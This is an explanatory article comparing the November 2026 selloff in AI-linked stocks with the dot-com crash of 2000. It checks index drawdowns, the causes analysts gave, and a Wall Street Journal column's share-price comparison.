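# Comparisons between the dot-com crash and the AI stock selloff of November 2026

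## What happened to AI stocks in the autumn of 2026?

The AI selloff of 2026 began after US stocks reached a record high on 6 October, and companies tied to artificial intelligence led the fall. By 20 November the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, had fallen 11.6%, and the Nasdaq Composite, which is weighted heavily towards technology companies, had fallen 18.1%. Prices then partly recovered before dropping again on 4 December. Commentators, including James Mackintosh of the Wall Street Journal, soon compared the episode with the dot-com crash. Mackintosh asked on 22 November whether an AI bubble had already burst.

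The dot-com crash was the fall in technology shares from March 2000 to October 2002, after a boom in which investors paid very high prices for internet, telecom and computer companies. The Nasdaq Composite lost 78% and the S&P 500 lost 49%, according to Kadoa's *The AI sell-off compared to well-known stock market crashes* (2026), a set of price charts from a data company. The S&P 500 took about seven years to return to its 2000 record close, and the Nasdaq took about fifteen.

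### Indexes, drawdowns and Wall Street's labels

A stock index tracks the combined price of a group of shares. The S&P 500 weights each company by its market value, so a fall in one very large company's shares can outweigh gains in dozens of smaller ones. The Nasdaq Composite covers shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange. The PHLX Semiconductor Index (the chip index) covers only chipmakers.

A drawdown is the percentage fall from a previous high to a later price. An index that peaks at 200 and drops to 170 has a drawdown of 15%. The high may be a closing high, which is the highest end-of-day price, or an intraday high, which is the highest price at any moment of trading. A drawdown measured from the intraday high is the same or slightly larger, because the intraday high is never below the closing high. Wall Street calls a fall of at least 10% a correction and a fall of at least 20% a bear market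 (Veiga, 2026, *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving*, Associated Press). These thresholds are round numbers, and crossing one has no automatic effect.

In a rotation, investors move money from one group of shares to another instead of leaving the market. This can look like a general fall when they sell shares in the largest companies. On 4 December the S&P 500 was down 1.5% an hour before the close even though more of its stocks had risen than fallen, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, contributed most to the index's fall.

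### The chip index peaked first

Chipmakers had led the rise. *Semiconductor stocks just had their best quarter ever* (Axios, 2026) reported that the chip index rose 87.8% in the second quarter of 2026, its best quarter in records that go back to 1994 and include the dot-com boom.

The chip index began to fall after 22 June, when it closed at 14,634.72, the record given by Ehsan (2026) in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*. Kadoa also dates the decline from that day, while EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026) measures from 6 October, when the index closed at 13,217.82, already 9.7% below the record. In June, FX Empire reported a record close on Thursday the 18th and a high of 14,461.79 that day, which fits a higher close the following Monday. After 6 October, the index fell for eight sessions in a row, its longest losing run since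 October 2008, and lost 15.7% over that run.

The size of the chip index's loss depends heavily on the starting date. On 4 December the index stood 36% below its June record, which is the true drawdown, and 29% below its October level, which is the fair figure to compare with the S&P 500 over the same weeks. The index had risen so steeply beforehand that it was still about 32% above its level at the end of 2025, which EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026) puts at 7,083.13.

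The broader indexes peaked on 6 October, when the S&P 500 closed at a record 7,818.93 and the Nasdaq Composite at a record 27,599.79, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). Nvidia, whose market value was approaching $6 trillion, and its rival Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) both set records that week. The chip index was still almost a tenth below its peak, so other chipmakers must have fallen since June. Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi, head of equities at the bank UBS, said on 6 October that the rally had narrowed, though she remained confident in AI's growth.

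### Five weeks of falls and rebounds

At first, the losses were mostly among chipmakers. Between 6 and 19 October the chip index fell 14.4%, while the S&P 500 fell only 1.6%. The losses spread on 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, when the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the chip index fell 12.25%. According to Kadoa, that was the S&P 500's worst day since April 2025, and at the close on 6 November the Nasdaq Composite was 10.9% below its record.

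Part of this soon reversed. On 12 November Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as its chief executive, and the next day the S&P 500 closed at 7,561.67, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026). That was only 3.3% below the record, but the worst week came later.

Nvidia's shares had fallen 17% in little more than a week by the time the company reported its results after the close on 17 November (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks fall for 4th straight day as AI sell-off deepens*, 2026). Quarterly revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $115.8 billion, well above the roughly $109 billion that Wall Street expected, and the company forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter. The shares rose in after-hours trading but gave up the gain the next day (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles*, 2026).

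On 19 November, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq in the largest initial public offering on record, priced at $83 a share. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026) reported that the shares opened at $111.50 and ended the day up 17%, while the S&P 500 lost 2% and Nvidia went from an early gain of nearly 5% to a loss of 3.3%. More than 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 fell that day, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). So investors were still willing to buy shares in a leading AI company, at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, while they were selling nearly everything else.

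The selloff spread to Anthropic on Friday 20 November, when its shares fell 8.5%. The S&P 500 fell 3.70% that day, its seventh loss in a row, and the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.28%. Nvidia dropped 14.01% after reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, was examining its accounting. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) gives these closing figures and puts Nvidia more than 40% below its October peak.

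At midday on the 20th, some analysts still read the selling as rotation. "Money is leaving tech, not the market," the analyst Luke Lango wrote in a note at 12:59 p.m. (quoted in Lichtenberg 2026, *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*). But ten of the S&P 500's eleven sectors finished the day lower.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November, and stocks rallied. Over Monday and Tuesday the S&P 500 gained 4.2% and the Nasdaq Composite 4.9%, based on the closes in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026), even though the chip index lost 7.88% on Tuesday. On Wednesday the S&P 500 fell as much as 3.2% before closing down 0.3%. Troise (2026) reported in *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* that the market still had its best week in more than a year.

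AI stocks fell again on Friday 4 December. Nvidia had said it would miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly report and expected to file by 9 December. According to press reports, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ended November with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, roughly flat over two months and nearly 20% short of its internal target for the quarter. Nvidia lost 7.81%, the S&P 500 fell 1.47% and the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.37%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). This time the move could fairly be called a rotation, since technology shares in the S&P 500 lost 3.8% while health care gained 1.6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026).

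Measured from the closing highs of 6 October, the drawdowns were:

| Close on | Event | S&P 500 | Below high | Nasdaq Composite | Below high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Record closes | 7,818.93 | – | 27,599.79 | – |
| 13 November | Day after Huang resigned | 7,561.67 | 3.3% | 25,136.27 | 8.9% |
| 17 November | Nvidia reported after the close | 7,340.53 | 6.1% | 24,328.38 | 11.9% |
| 19 November | Anthropic listed | 7,175.83 | 8.2% | 23,879.20 | 13.5% |
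| 20 November | Seventh straight loss for the S&P 500 | 6,910.39 | 11.6% | 22,617.73 | 18.1% |
| 25 November | Two days after the rally | 7,182.78 | 8.1% | 23,585.80 | 14.5% |
| 4 December | Nvidia and OpenAI news | 7,297.07 | 6.7% | 24,186.78 | 12.4% |

On 20 November, the S&P 500 was in a correction and the Nasdaq Composite was about two percentage points short of a bear market. But Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026), citing the news agency UPI, reports that the Nasdaq-100, which holds the exchange's largest non-financial companies, briefly traded more than 20% below its high that day. By 4 December, the S&P 500 had regained about two-fifths of its losses and the Nasdaq Composite a little under a third.

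### The causes that reporters and analysts gave

Most accounts name the same few causes, and Veiga's explainer of 21 November lists nearly all of them. Some fit the timing of the selloff better than others.

Doubt about returns came up most often. Technology companies were spending enormous sums on chips and data centers, and investors feared that demand for both would fade if AI earned less than its promoters had promised. Nvidia's revenue is its customers' spending, so a record quarter shows that they were still buying but not whether they will earn the money back. OpenAI's stalled revenue is more direct evidence because, as Ehsan explains, income from AI software pays for the data center budgets that turn into chip orders. But that news arrived two weeks after the worst of the selling, so it can explain the selling on 4 December but not on 20 November.

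Investors also worried about borrowing costs, because AI companies were increasingly selling bonds to pay for construction and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, looked set to raise interest rates. It had held its main rate at 3.75% to 4% in October, but the minutes of that meeting, published on 18 November, showed that almost all its officials thought a December rise would probably be right. Higher rates make loans more expensive and also push down share prices, because safer investments then pay more. In the Newsweek article *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, Croucher (2026) argued that in the selloff, investors were judging how companies were financing AI more than AI itself.

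Long-term interest rates in general cannot have set off the selloff by themselves, because they were lower after it than when stocks were setting records. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, a benchmark for long-term borrowing, closed at 5.31% on 5 October, its highest since 2002, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher despite surging Treasury yields* (2026). Stocks set records that day and the next. By 4 December the yield was down to 5.02%. But the extra interest that lenders wanted from riskier AI borrowers may have risen. Lango pointed to SpaceX, the rocket company that also has an AI business, which had to offer 8.3% on a $32 billion debt sale.

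Politics fits the timing of the 5 November fall better. Newly elected Democrats were promising to crack down on the AI industry amid a public backlash against data centers. Texas and Georgia, two big states that had offered incentives for data centers, elected governors who had vowed to stop new construction. On 20 November President Trump also threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad.

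Huang resigned, in Croucher's account, amid a personal scandal involving a suspected Chinese asset, and lawmakers and regulators began to look more closely at Nvidia, some of whose most advanced chips had ended up in China. The S&P 500 began a seven-day losing run on the day he resigned, Nvidia lost 23% in the week to 20 November, and the market jumped when he came back. His departure and return probably affected prices, but the chip index had already lost 15.7% in eight sessions in October and 12.25% in one day on 5 November, before he resigned, and it lost another 6.4% on 4 December, after his return. Karan Ramchandani, managing partner at Post Oak Group, told Veiga that Huang's departure may have been the catalyst for concerns that had been building, which seems about right.

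Analysts who agreed on the causes still disagreed about how to interpret the selloff. David Trainer, who runs the research firm New Constructs, told Veiga that a bubble was popping and had much further to go. Dan Ives, a technology analyst who had long been optimistic about the sector, called the selling panic-driven and likened it to the market drops of March 2020 and April 2025.

Two of the causes were unique to 2026: the turmoil at Nvidia and the backlash against data centers, whose opponents won office in the midterm elections. The other two have clear counterparts in the dot-com years. The Federal Reserve was also raising rates in early 2000, and telecom companies had spent heavily on networks before there was demand for them, a precedent that Croucher cites. But one pressure on rates was new in 2026. Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, said on 19 November that the AI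 build-out was adding to inflation, which would mean that the boom was helping to raise its own borrowing costs.

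## What did James Mackintosh compare, and do his figures hold up?

Mackintosh (2026), in *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, compared how far seven technology shares fell in 2000 with how far the same seven fell in 2026, and found the declines similar. His figures match published prices wherever the two overlap. But the seven shares represent the market of 2000 much better than the market of 2026. On average, they fell about as far as the Nasdaq Composite in 2000, but nearly three times as far as the Nasdaq in 2026.

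### The argument of the column

While investors were still asking whether AI shares were in a bubble (a rise in prices far beyond what later profits could justify), Mackintosh asked whether one had already popped. He looked at well-known technology companies of the dot-com era that still exist and measured how far the shares of each had fallen from their high by the end of 2000 and again in 2026.

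| Company | Main products | Fall in 2000 | Fall in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Processors | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | Databases, cloud computing | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | Network equipment | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | Memory chips | 63% | 53% |
| Qualcomm | Smartphone chips | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | Data storage drives | 37% | 60% |
| Nvidia | Graphics chips, later AI chips | 62% | 48% |
| Simple average | | 52% | 51% |

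The column doesn't include the averages, but they support its general impression. Individual companies match much less closely. Only Intel's two falls are within five percentage points of each other. Oracle and Seagate, which held up best in 2000, each lost 23 points more in 2026, while Cisco lost 22 points less. Mackintosh concluded only that, from these numbers alone, it would be hard to call one year an obvious burst bubble and the other not.

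He also compared the wider market in the two years. In 2000 the S&P 500 fell almost 15% from its high to the end of the year, even though investors were moving heavily into cheap shares and defensive ones (those of companies whose sales hold up in bad times). Utilities and consumer staples, such as food and household goods, both rose more than 40%. In 2026 the S&P 500 was down 12% from its intraday high, again despite such a shift, with health care shares up 24% since late April.

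Mackintosh also suggested a cause. According to *WSJ увидела сходство распродаж акций ИИ с крахом доткомов* (2026), a summary of his column by the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, he saw a speculative bubble deflating in data centers and their equipment. He cited Micron, whose shares nearly quadrupled in three months and then lost more than half their value. He also cited CoreWeave, a data center operator backed by Nvidia, whose shares more than quadrupled after it listed in 2025 and then fell back to the listing price.

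Mackintosh thought the big difference was that the dot-com bust led to a recession, which weakened industries the bust had otherwise spared and set off another deep selloff in 2001. The American economy was still holding up in November 2026, although he described ways in which falling shares could hurt it. He left open whether the selling would continue as it had after 2000.

### Checking the figures

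The S&P 500 fell 11.6% from its record close on 6 October to its close on 20 November. Mackintosh measured the fall from the index's high during trading on 6 October, which was almost 7,845 according to dpa-AFX's *Aktien New York Schluss* (2026). That gives 11.9%, which he rounded to 12%.

The same choice makes a bigger difference for 2000. The S&P 500 reached both its intraday high of 1,552.87 and its closing high of 1,527.46 on 24 March (Elfenbein, 2013, *Recent March Turning Points*). It ended the year at 1,320.28 (Tymkiw, 2000, *Wall St. ends a tough year*).

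| S&P 500 | High | Later close | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, from the intraday high | 1,552.87 | 1,320.28 | 15.0% |
| 2000, from the closing high | 1,527.46 | 1,320.28 | 13.6% |
| 2026, from the intraday high | about 7,845 | 6,910.39 | 11.9% |
| 2026, from the closing high | 7,818.93 | 6,910.39 | 11.6% |

Mackintosh's "almost 15%" is right, and it is comparable with his 12% because both are measured from the intraday high. Comparing the 11.6% fall for 2026, which is measured from the closing high, with his 15% for 2000 mixes two methods and widens the gap between the years to 3.4 percentage points. Measured from closing highs, the gap is 1.9 points. The S&P 500 lost almost twice that on 20 November alone, so the two falls were very similar in size.

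Year-end prices also support his share figures for 2000. Tymkiw lists closes for four of the seven companies: $30.06 for Intel, $29.06 for Oracle, $38.25 for Cisco and $82.19 for Qualcomm. With those closes, Mackintosh's percentages imply highs of about $75, $46, $80 and $179 respectively. Cisco's record close, in March 2000, was just over $80, and Intel's, at the end of that August, was just under $75. The check for 2026 is rougher, but Xinhua reported that Nvidia had lost more than 40% since 6 October, which is compatible with Mackintosh's 48%.

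The figures for rotation are harder to interpret. p2000.us' *Markets* reports that the Dow Jones Utility Average rose 45.45% in 2000, which fits the "more than 40%" figure for utilities. Other reports from the time describe the same movement of money. The cigarette maker Philip Morris was the best performer in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, and Tymkiw noted that Sysco, a food distributor, had beaten Cisco.

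The 24% gain for health care in 2026 is measured from late April, more than five months before the S&P 500's high and in the middle of the best quarter on record for chip shares. Some of that gain may therefore have come while AI shares were still rising, and that part cannot reflect investors fleeing the selloff. A gain measured from 6 October would have been better evidence of rotation.

### Every share has its own high

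Each of the seven falls is measured from that company's own high, and the highs came at different times. In 2000 Cisco peaked in March and Intel in August. The indexes also peaked at different times that year. The Los Angeles Times' *Bull Market Made Final Charge Three Years Ago* dates the Dow's peak to 14 January, the Nasdaq's to 10 March, the S&P 500's to 24 March and the New York Stock Exchange composite's to 1 September. In 2026 the chip index peaked on 22 June and Nvidia on 6 October.

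Adding up each share's loss from its own high overstates what a holder of all the shares lost if the highs came on different dates. Suppose that between January and August, share A falls from $100 to $50 and share B rises from $50 to $100. By December, A is still at $50 and B has fallen back to $50. Each is down 50% from its high. But a portfolio with one of each is worth $150 in both January and August and $100 in December, so it is down only 33% from its high.

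An index behaves like that portfolio. If its membership stays the same, its fall from its high can't exceed a suitably weighted average of its members' falls from their own highs. Measuring each share from its own high enlarges the seven falls in both 2000 and 2026, so it doesn't clearly favor either year. But it explains part of the gap between the shares' 51% fall and the S&P 500's 12%, and only the rest comes from how unevenly the selling was spread.

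Measuring the falls of 2026 from the year's high, as Kommersant describes them, also understates the losses of companies whose shares peaked earlier. Oracle's shares peaked in September 2025, after the company reported a surge in orders for AI computing, so their fall from that peak is larger than 60%. If the 2025 high was a quarter above the 2026 high, for example, the loss would be 68%.

A drawdown also leaves out the rise that came before it. Micron's shares nearly quadrupled in three months and then lost 53%, so investors who held them from the start of that rise had still nearly doubled their money. Qualcomm was a more extreme case in 2000. Its shares had risen 2,622% in 1999, to about 27 times their starting price, and a 54% fall from around that level left them at roughly twelve times their price at the start of 1999.

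CoreWeave's case is worse than either. A share that more than quadruples and then returns to its starting price has fallen more than 75%, and people who bought at the listing have gained nothing. The same percentage fall can therefore erase all of a share's earlier gains or only part of them, and readers cannot tell which from the seven figures.

### Nine months against six weeks

The S&P 500's fall in 2000 took just over nine months, from 24 March to 29 December, while the fall in 2026 took about six weeks. On the face of it, the AI selloff was much faster, because the index fell nearly as far in about a sixth of the time.

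That impression is misleading, because the selling in 2000 came in bursts. The Nasdaq lost about a third of its value within a few weeks that spring. *The Nasdaq Plunge 15 Years On* (Elfenbein, 2015) recounts that the index recovered a little after May, and many investors thought the worst was over, before another wave of selling in the autumn. In the six weeks to 20 November 2026, the Nasdaq lost 18.1%. Technology shares therefore fell much less in 2026 than they did over a similar period in the spring of 2000.

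The end dates also differ in kind. The 2000 comparison ends on the last trading day of the year, 29 December, when the Nasdaq had already risen 5.9% from the year's low of 2,332.78 on 20 December. For 2026, Mackintosh used the latest prices available, which happened to come at the end of the worst week for stocks since April 2025. Troise reported that the next week was the best in more than a year.

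On 20 November the S&P 500's fall was 86% as large as its fall in the first phase of the dot-com crash, the part that ended with the year 2000. By 4 December it was only about half as large. Mackintosh could not have known this, and a new fall could restore the likeness, but a comparison that changes so much in nine trading days is not a firm one. (The seven shares may have recovered more or less than the index did.)

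The timing of the recession also weakens the difference he stressed most. The American recession began in March 2001, after the nine months he measured. When Tymkiw wrote at the end of December 2000, economic growth had already slowed by half, but forecasters still expected corporate profits to grow at a high single-digit rate in the coming year, and some analysts expected shares to rise. Neither selloff had come with a recession at the same stage, so the absence of one in November 2026 distinguishes that month from 2001 but not from the end of 2000.

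### The companies that are missing

Mackintosh chose companies that are "still around", because each needed a figure for 2026 as well as for the earlier year. This leaves out companies that failed, which introduces survivorship bias. *NASDAQ Peaked at 5,132.52 On March 10th, 2000* (2010) lists the online toy shop eToys, the grocery service Webvan and the pet supplier Pets.com among the failures.

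Internet shares as a group fell further than the seven survivors. The Dow Jones Internet index lost 65% in 2000, according to Tymkiw, and the ISDEX, another index of internet shares, lost 58%, according to InternetNews' *Nasdaq Ends Worst Year Ever On A Down Note*. Those losses are measured from the start of the year, so the losses from each index's high were at least as large. The seven had lost an average of 52% from their highs. A list of survivors therefore makes 2000 look milder than it was and its losses easier for 2026 to match.

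The 2026 figures also leave out companies because they were not on the stock market in 2000. CoreWeave had fallen more than three-quarters from its high, about as much as Amazon fell in 2000. But Anthropic was trading at around $89 on its second day, still above its offering price of $83. Including these newer companies could raise or lower the 2026 average.

The absence of Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon matters more. All three are hyperscalers, the largest cloud-computing companies, and are among the main buyers of AI equipment. Alphabet has no figure for 2000 because Google did not list its shares until 2004, but Microsoft and Amazon were already public, and both survived. By Tymkiw's figures, Microsoft's shares fell about 60% in 2000 and Amazon's more than 75%, so including them would have raised the average fall for that year to at least 55%.

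In 2026 the same companies would almost certainly have made the average loss smaller. They are so large that if they had fallen by half, as the seven did, the Nasdaq would have lost far more than 18%. Adding Microsoft and Amazon to the table would probably have turned the one-point difference between 52% and 51% into a clear gap.

Most of the seven remaining companies sell hardware. Four make chips, Seagate makes storage drives and Cisco makes network equipment. Only Oracle mainly sells software and cloud services. The list fits Mackintosh's view that the bubble was in hardware and data centers, but it can't be used to test that view because it includes almost none of the companies that would show whether the damage had spread.

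The falls on the list also didn't all have the same cause. Qualcomm dropped about 12% on the morning of 5 November after reporting weak sales of smartphone chips, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI wipeout erases post-election rally* (2026). AI shares were also falling hard that morning, so nobody can say how much of the drop was due to the weak chip sales. Seagate's two figures belong to different listings, as Mackintosh acknowledged, because the company merged with another after the boom and later became independent again.

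Nvidia had changed even more. In 2000 it was a young maker of graphics chips, and by October 2026 its market value was approaching $6 trillion. The nearly 4,800 companies on the Nasdaq were together worth $3.6 trillion at the end of 2000, according to a Nasdaq release carried by Mondo Visione. A 48% fall in Nvidia comes to roughly $2.8 trillion, more than the $2.5 trillion that Tymkiw gives for the market's losses in 2000, though a dollar bought more in 2000. A table that counts every company once doesn't show these differences in size.

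### The same test on whole indexes

An index avoids most of these problems because it includes the companies that later failed, weights each company by its size, and measures every loss from a single date.

| Measure | High to end of 2000 | High to 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 13.6% | 11.6% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 51.1% | 18.1% |
| Average of Mackintosh's seven shares | 52% | 51% |

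The Nasdaq fell 51% in 2000, from a closing high of 5,048.62 on 10 March to 2,470.52 at the end of the year. This was almost the same as the average fall of the seven shares, so they were a fair sample of the technology market that year. In 2026 the seven lost 51% while the Nasdaq lost 18.1%. By then they represented the hardest-hit part of the market, and most of the similarity between the two years depends on this change.

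By the end of 2000, the dot-com crash had also undone much more of the preceding boom than the 2026 selloff had. The Nasdaq gained 86.5% in 1999 and another 24% by 10 March 2000, but it ended that year only about 13% above its level at the start of 1999. The Associated Press' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) reported that the fall on 20 November had just wiped out the Nasdaq's gains for the year.

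The S&P 500 is the only index that fell by a similar amount in both years. In 2000 it fell less than 14% while the Nasdaq fell 51%. In 2026 it fell almost as much as in 2000, though the Nasdaq fell only 18%.

One reason is that AI companies made up so much of the market. Their large market values had driven the market's gains in 2026 and were now driving its losses, the Associated Press explained. "No market can weather a proper unwind of the tech trade," Bénédicte Lowe, a strategist at the bank BNP Paribas, said on 20 November, according to Xinhua.

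Another reason is that other shares cushioned the fall more in 2000. With one trading day left that year, shares in 278 of the S&P 500's companies were up for the year and 216 were down, according to a Standard & Poor's count that Tymkiw cites. According to Kommersant's summary, the selling in 2000 hit a wide range of companies, while the selling in 2026 hit mainly those tied to AI. That contrast needs qualifying, because shares in most large American companies rose during the first phase of the dot-com crash.

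Some critics of the comparison use an even less suitable yardstick, the full dot-com crash. Newman (2026), in *Rick on CNN*, argued that a fall of 18% is not a burst bubble because the Nasdaq lost 78% in that crash. That loss took more than two and a half years, and no crash would meet this standard in its first six weeks, so Mackintosh was right to use the first phase instead. The fairer comparison still supports a weaker form of Newman's conclusion, because 18% is only about a third of 51%.

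Chip shares come closer to supporting Mackintosh. The four chipmakers on his list fell by 54% to 63% from their highs to the end of 2000, and by 42% to 64% in 2026. The chip index lost 87% over the whole dot-com crash, and it was 36% below its June record on 6 November 2026, according to Kadoa. A different index, Standard & Poor's own semiconductor index, fell 38% between 6 October and 20 November, according to Newman. The 2026 index falls are severe but well short of what most of the four chipmakers had lost by the end of 2000.

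### A narrow bubble

A defender of the column could reasonably answer the Nasdaq figures by saying that, if the bubble was in data centers and their equipment, the relevant index is the one that holds those companies. Broad indexes would fall later or less because they also contain businesses that never took part in the boom. By early November the market roughly fit this pattern, with the chip index down 36% and the S&P 500 down only 6%. In a 5 November note quoted by Xinhua, the research firm MRB Partners wrote that "a shakeout among the most speculative parts of the theme is underway".

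The year 2000 also supports this reply. The S&P 500 fell only 10% that year, while internet shares lost around 60%. An investor who looked only at the broad index would have missed the bursting of the bubble, so the modest fall in the S&P 500 in 2026 doesn't prove that AI shares were sound.

The same pattern had appeared in July 2026, when chip, memory and equipment shares fell while most American shares rose, according to Huxiu's *AI股回调与2000年互联网泡沫历史比较* (2026), a commentary published in August. On 28 July the Nasdaq-100 closed 9.5% below its high of 2 June. The commentary described this as a repricing of one crowded sector, without a general collapse in company profits.

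Later events fit both readings. The Nasdaq-100 recovered and set a new record on 6 October, dpa-AFX reported, so the trouble in July did not spread at the time. But the chip index never regained its June high, and someone who believes in a narrow bubble could reasonably say that it burst in July and that the broad indexes followed four months later.

The reply is weak because chip shares often fall this far without a bubble on the scale of 2000. According to Kadoa's figures, the chip index lost 35% in the Covid crash of 2020, 47% in the decline of 2022 and 40% in the one that ended in April 2025. Counting from each high, it regained its old record in about three and a half months, two years and fourteen months respectively. After the dot-com crash, it took almost eighteen years. A fall of 36% is therefore ordinary for chipmakers, even in declines from which they recover within about two years.

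Picking the most exposed shares after a fall makes the problem worse. Some group of companies will always have done much worse than the market, and it is easy to call that group the bubble afterwards. Mackintosh avoided the most blatant form of this with his seven companies, which he chose because they were big names in 2000. But the companies that best fit his account are his extra examples, Micron and CoreWeave, which he seems to have picked because they had risen and fallen so sharply.

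The fall of more than 75% in CoreWeave's share price is still hard to explain as an ordinary bad year for chips. It is comparable to Amazon's fall in 2000, and CoreWeave, unlike Micron, had lost all its gains since listing. The case for a burst bubble is therefore strongest for companies that rent out AI computing power and weaker for chipmakers. An 18% fall does not support the claim that a bubble burst across the technology market as a whole.

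## How did the fall of 2000 become a three-year crash?

The fall in technology shares in 2000 became a three-year crash because it cut off funding to the industry's customers. Internet and telecom start-ups had bought much of their equipment with investors' cash. When share prices fell, investors stopped funding them, the start-ups stopped ordering, and their suppliers' profits collapsed. Many shares that had looked cheap in the summer of 2000 turned out to be expensive because the profits investors expected never came.

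### From the peak to the low

The Nasdaq Composite more than tripled in less than 18 months before peaking on 10 March 2000, according to a Deutsche Bank analysis that Fortune (2025) reported. By 14 April it had fallen 34%, based on closing prices. A court had ruled against Microsoft in an antitrust case that month, and investors pulled money out of internet funds, whose managers then had to sell shares to repay them. Huxiu's *科网泡沫，最后120天* (2026), a commentary on the bubble's last 120 days, describes these forced sales and puts the fall at 36%.

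The index then went through three big rallies before it reached its low.

| Close on | Nasdaq Composite | Change since the row above | Below the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2000 | 5,048.62 | – | – |
| 23 May 2000 | 3,164.55 | −37% | 37% |
| 17 July 2000 | 4,274.67 | +35% | 15% |
| 4 April 2001 | 1,638.80 | −62% | 68% |
| 22 May 2001 | 2,313.85 | +41% | 54% |
| 21 September 2001 | 1,423.19 | −38% | 72% |
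| 4 January 2002 | 2,059.38 | +45% | 59% |
| 9 October 2002 | 1,114.11 | −46% | 78% |

The summer rally of 2000 nearly matched the spring fall in percentage terms, but it left the Nasdaq 15% below its peak because the gain started from a smaller base. An index that falls 37% from 100 stands at 63, and a 35% gain then brings it to only 85. Returning from 63 to 100 would take a 59% gain. By October 2002, the Nasdaq had to rise to about four and a half times its level to regain its record.

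The two later rallies were even larger and also failed, so a strong rebound is poor evidence that a crash has ended. The Nasdaq rebounded only 7% between 20 November and 4 December 2026, which is even weaker evidence.

Technology companies' profit forecasts began to fall in September 2000, according to JRJ's *AI股崩盘只是开始？* (2026), a Chinese press report on a note by Dario Perkins, a strategist at the research firm TS Lombard. The Nasdaq ended the year at about half its March peak. Someone who bought the index then would still have lost 55% by October 2002.

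Most of the S&P 500's decline came after the nine months that Mackintosh compared with 2026. At the end of 2000, the index was less than 14% below its record close. At its low, it was 49% below that record, and someone who had bought at the end of 2000 had lost about 41%. The Nasdaq, however, had already halved during those nine months.

### How long prices took to recover

After the dot-com crash, the S&P 500 took about seven years to recover, the Nasdaq fifteen and the chip index nearly eighteen. These are worst cases because Kadoa measures from each index's record close to its first close at or above that level, which is the wait for someone who bought on the day of the record. The figures also leave out dividends, which would have shortened most of the waits.

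The S&P 500 fell further in the 2008 financial crisis than in the dot-com crash, losing 57%, but it recovered sooner, in 5.5 years.

Some of the boom's leading companies took longer to recover than any of the indexes. Cisco's shares did not close above their March 2000 high until December 2025 (Tiarsmith, *In March 2000, Cisco Briefly Became The World's Most Valuable Company*, 2026). Intel did not pass its pre-crash peak until April 2026, and Corning, a glassmaker that supplies optical fiber, had passed its September 2000 record by mid-May (Invezz, *AI’s time machine*, 2026). Optimism about AI helped lift both stocks.

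Shareholders lost money even in established companies with real products. The Globe and Mail's *Why the bursting of the AI bubble would be a much more* puts the combined return of seven giants of the boom (Microsoft, General Electric, Cisco, Intel, NTT, Lucent and Nokia) at minus 60% over the following ten years.

### How falling shares stopped the orders

Many internet and telecom start-ups had little revenue and no profit. They raised money by selling shares to the public, selling stakes to venture capital funds, and issuing high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default. They spent much of the money on network equipment and computers.

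Those purchases raised the suppliers' profits and share prices, and the rising share prices made investors more willing to fund the next start-up. Huxiu likens the process to someone trying to climb by stepping on their own feet. By its account, the stock market had come to drive the internet economy, because companies without revenue depended on it for cash and equipment makers depended on those companies for sales.

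The same links worked in reverse after March 2000. Lower share prices made it hard for start-ups to sell new shares, and companies still losing money began to run out of cash and cut their orders. Suppliers then earned less, their shares fell further, and investors became even less willing to invest.

Pets.com shows how quickly a start-up could run through its money. The online pet shop was one of 17 internet companies that advertised during the 2000 Super Bowl, according to Prof G Media. It raised $82.5 million by going public the following month and shut down within a year.

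Accounts differ on which companies fell first. Prof G Media says companies that sold to consumers failed first, and that the damage later reached those that sold to other businesses, because corporate customers take longer to decide and are slower to leave. Sun Microsystems, which supplied computers to consumer start-ups and was worth $205 billion at its peak in 2000, belonged to this later group. Huxiu says business-to-business internet companies collapsed first, because investors had never found a convincing explanation of how they would make money. The two accounts are at least partly compatible, because Huxiu describes share prices and Prof G Media describes failing businesses.

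Suppliers' sales did not immediately reflect the full drop in demand because suppliers had backlogs of orders they had accepted but not yet filled. Suppose a company can ship 100 machines a month and has a backlog of 300 when new orders fall from 120 a month to 40. It can keep shipping 100 a month for five months by filling 40 new orders and 60 old ones each month. In the sixth month the backlog is gone and shipments fall to 40, a 60% drop that comes five months after demand fell by two-thirds.

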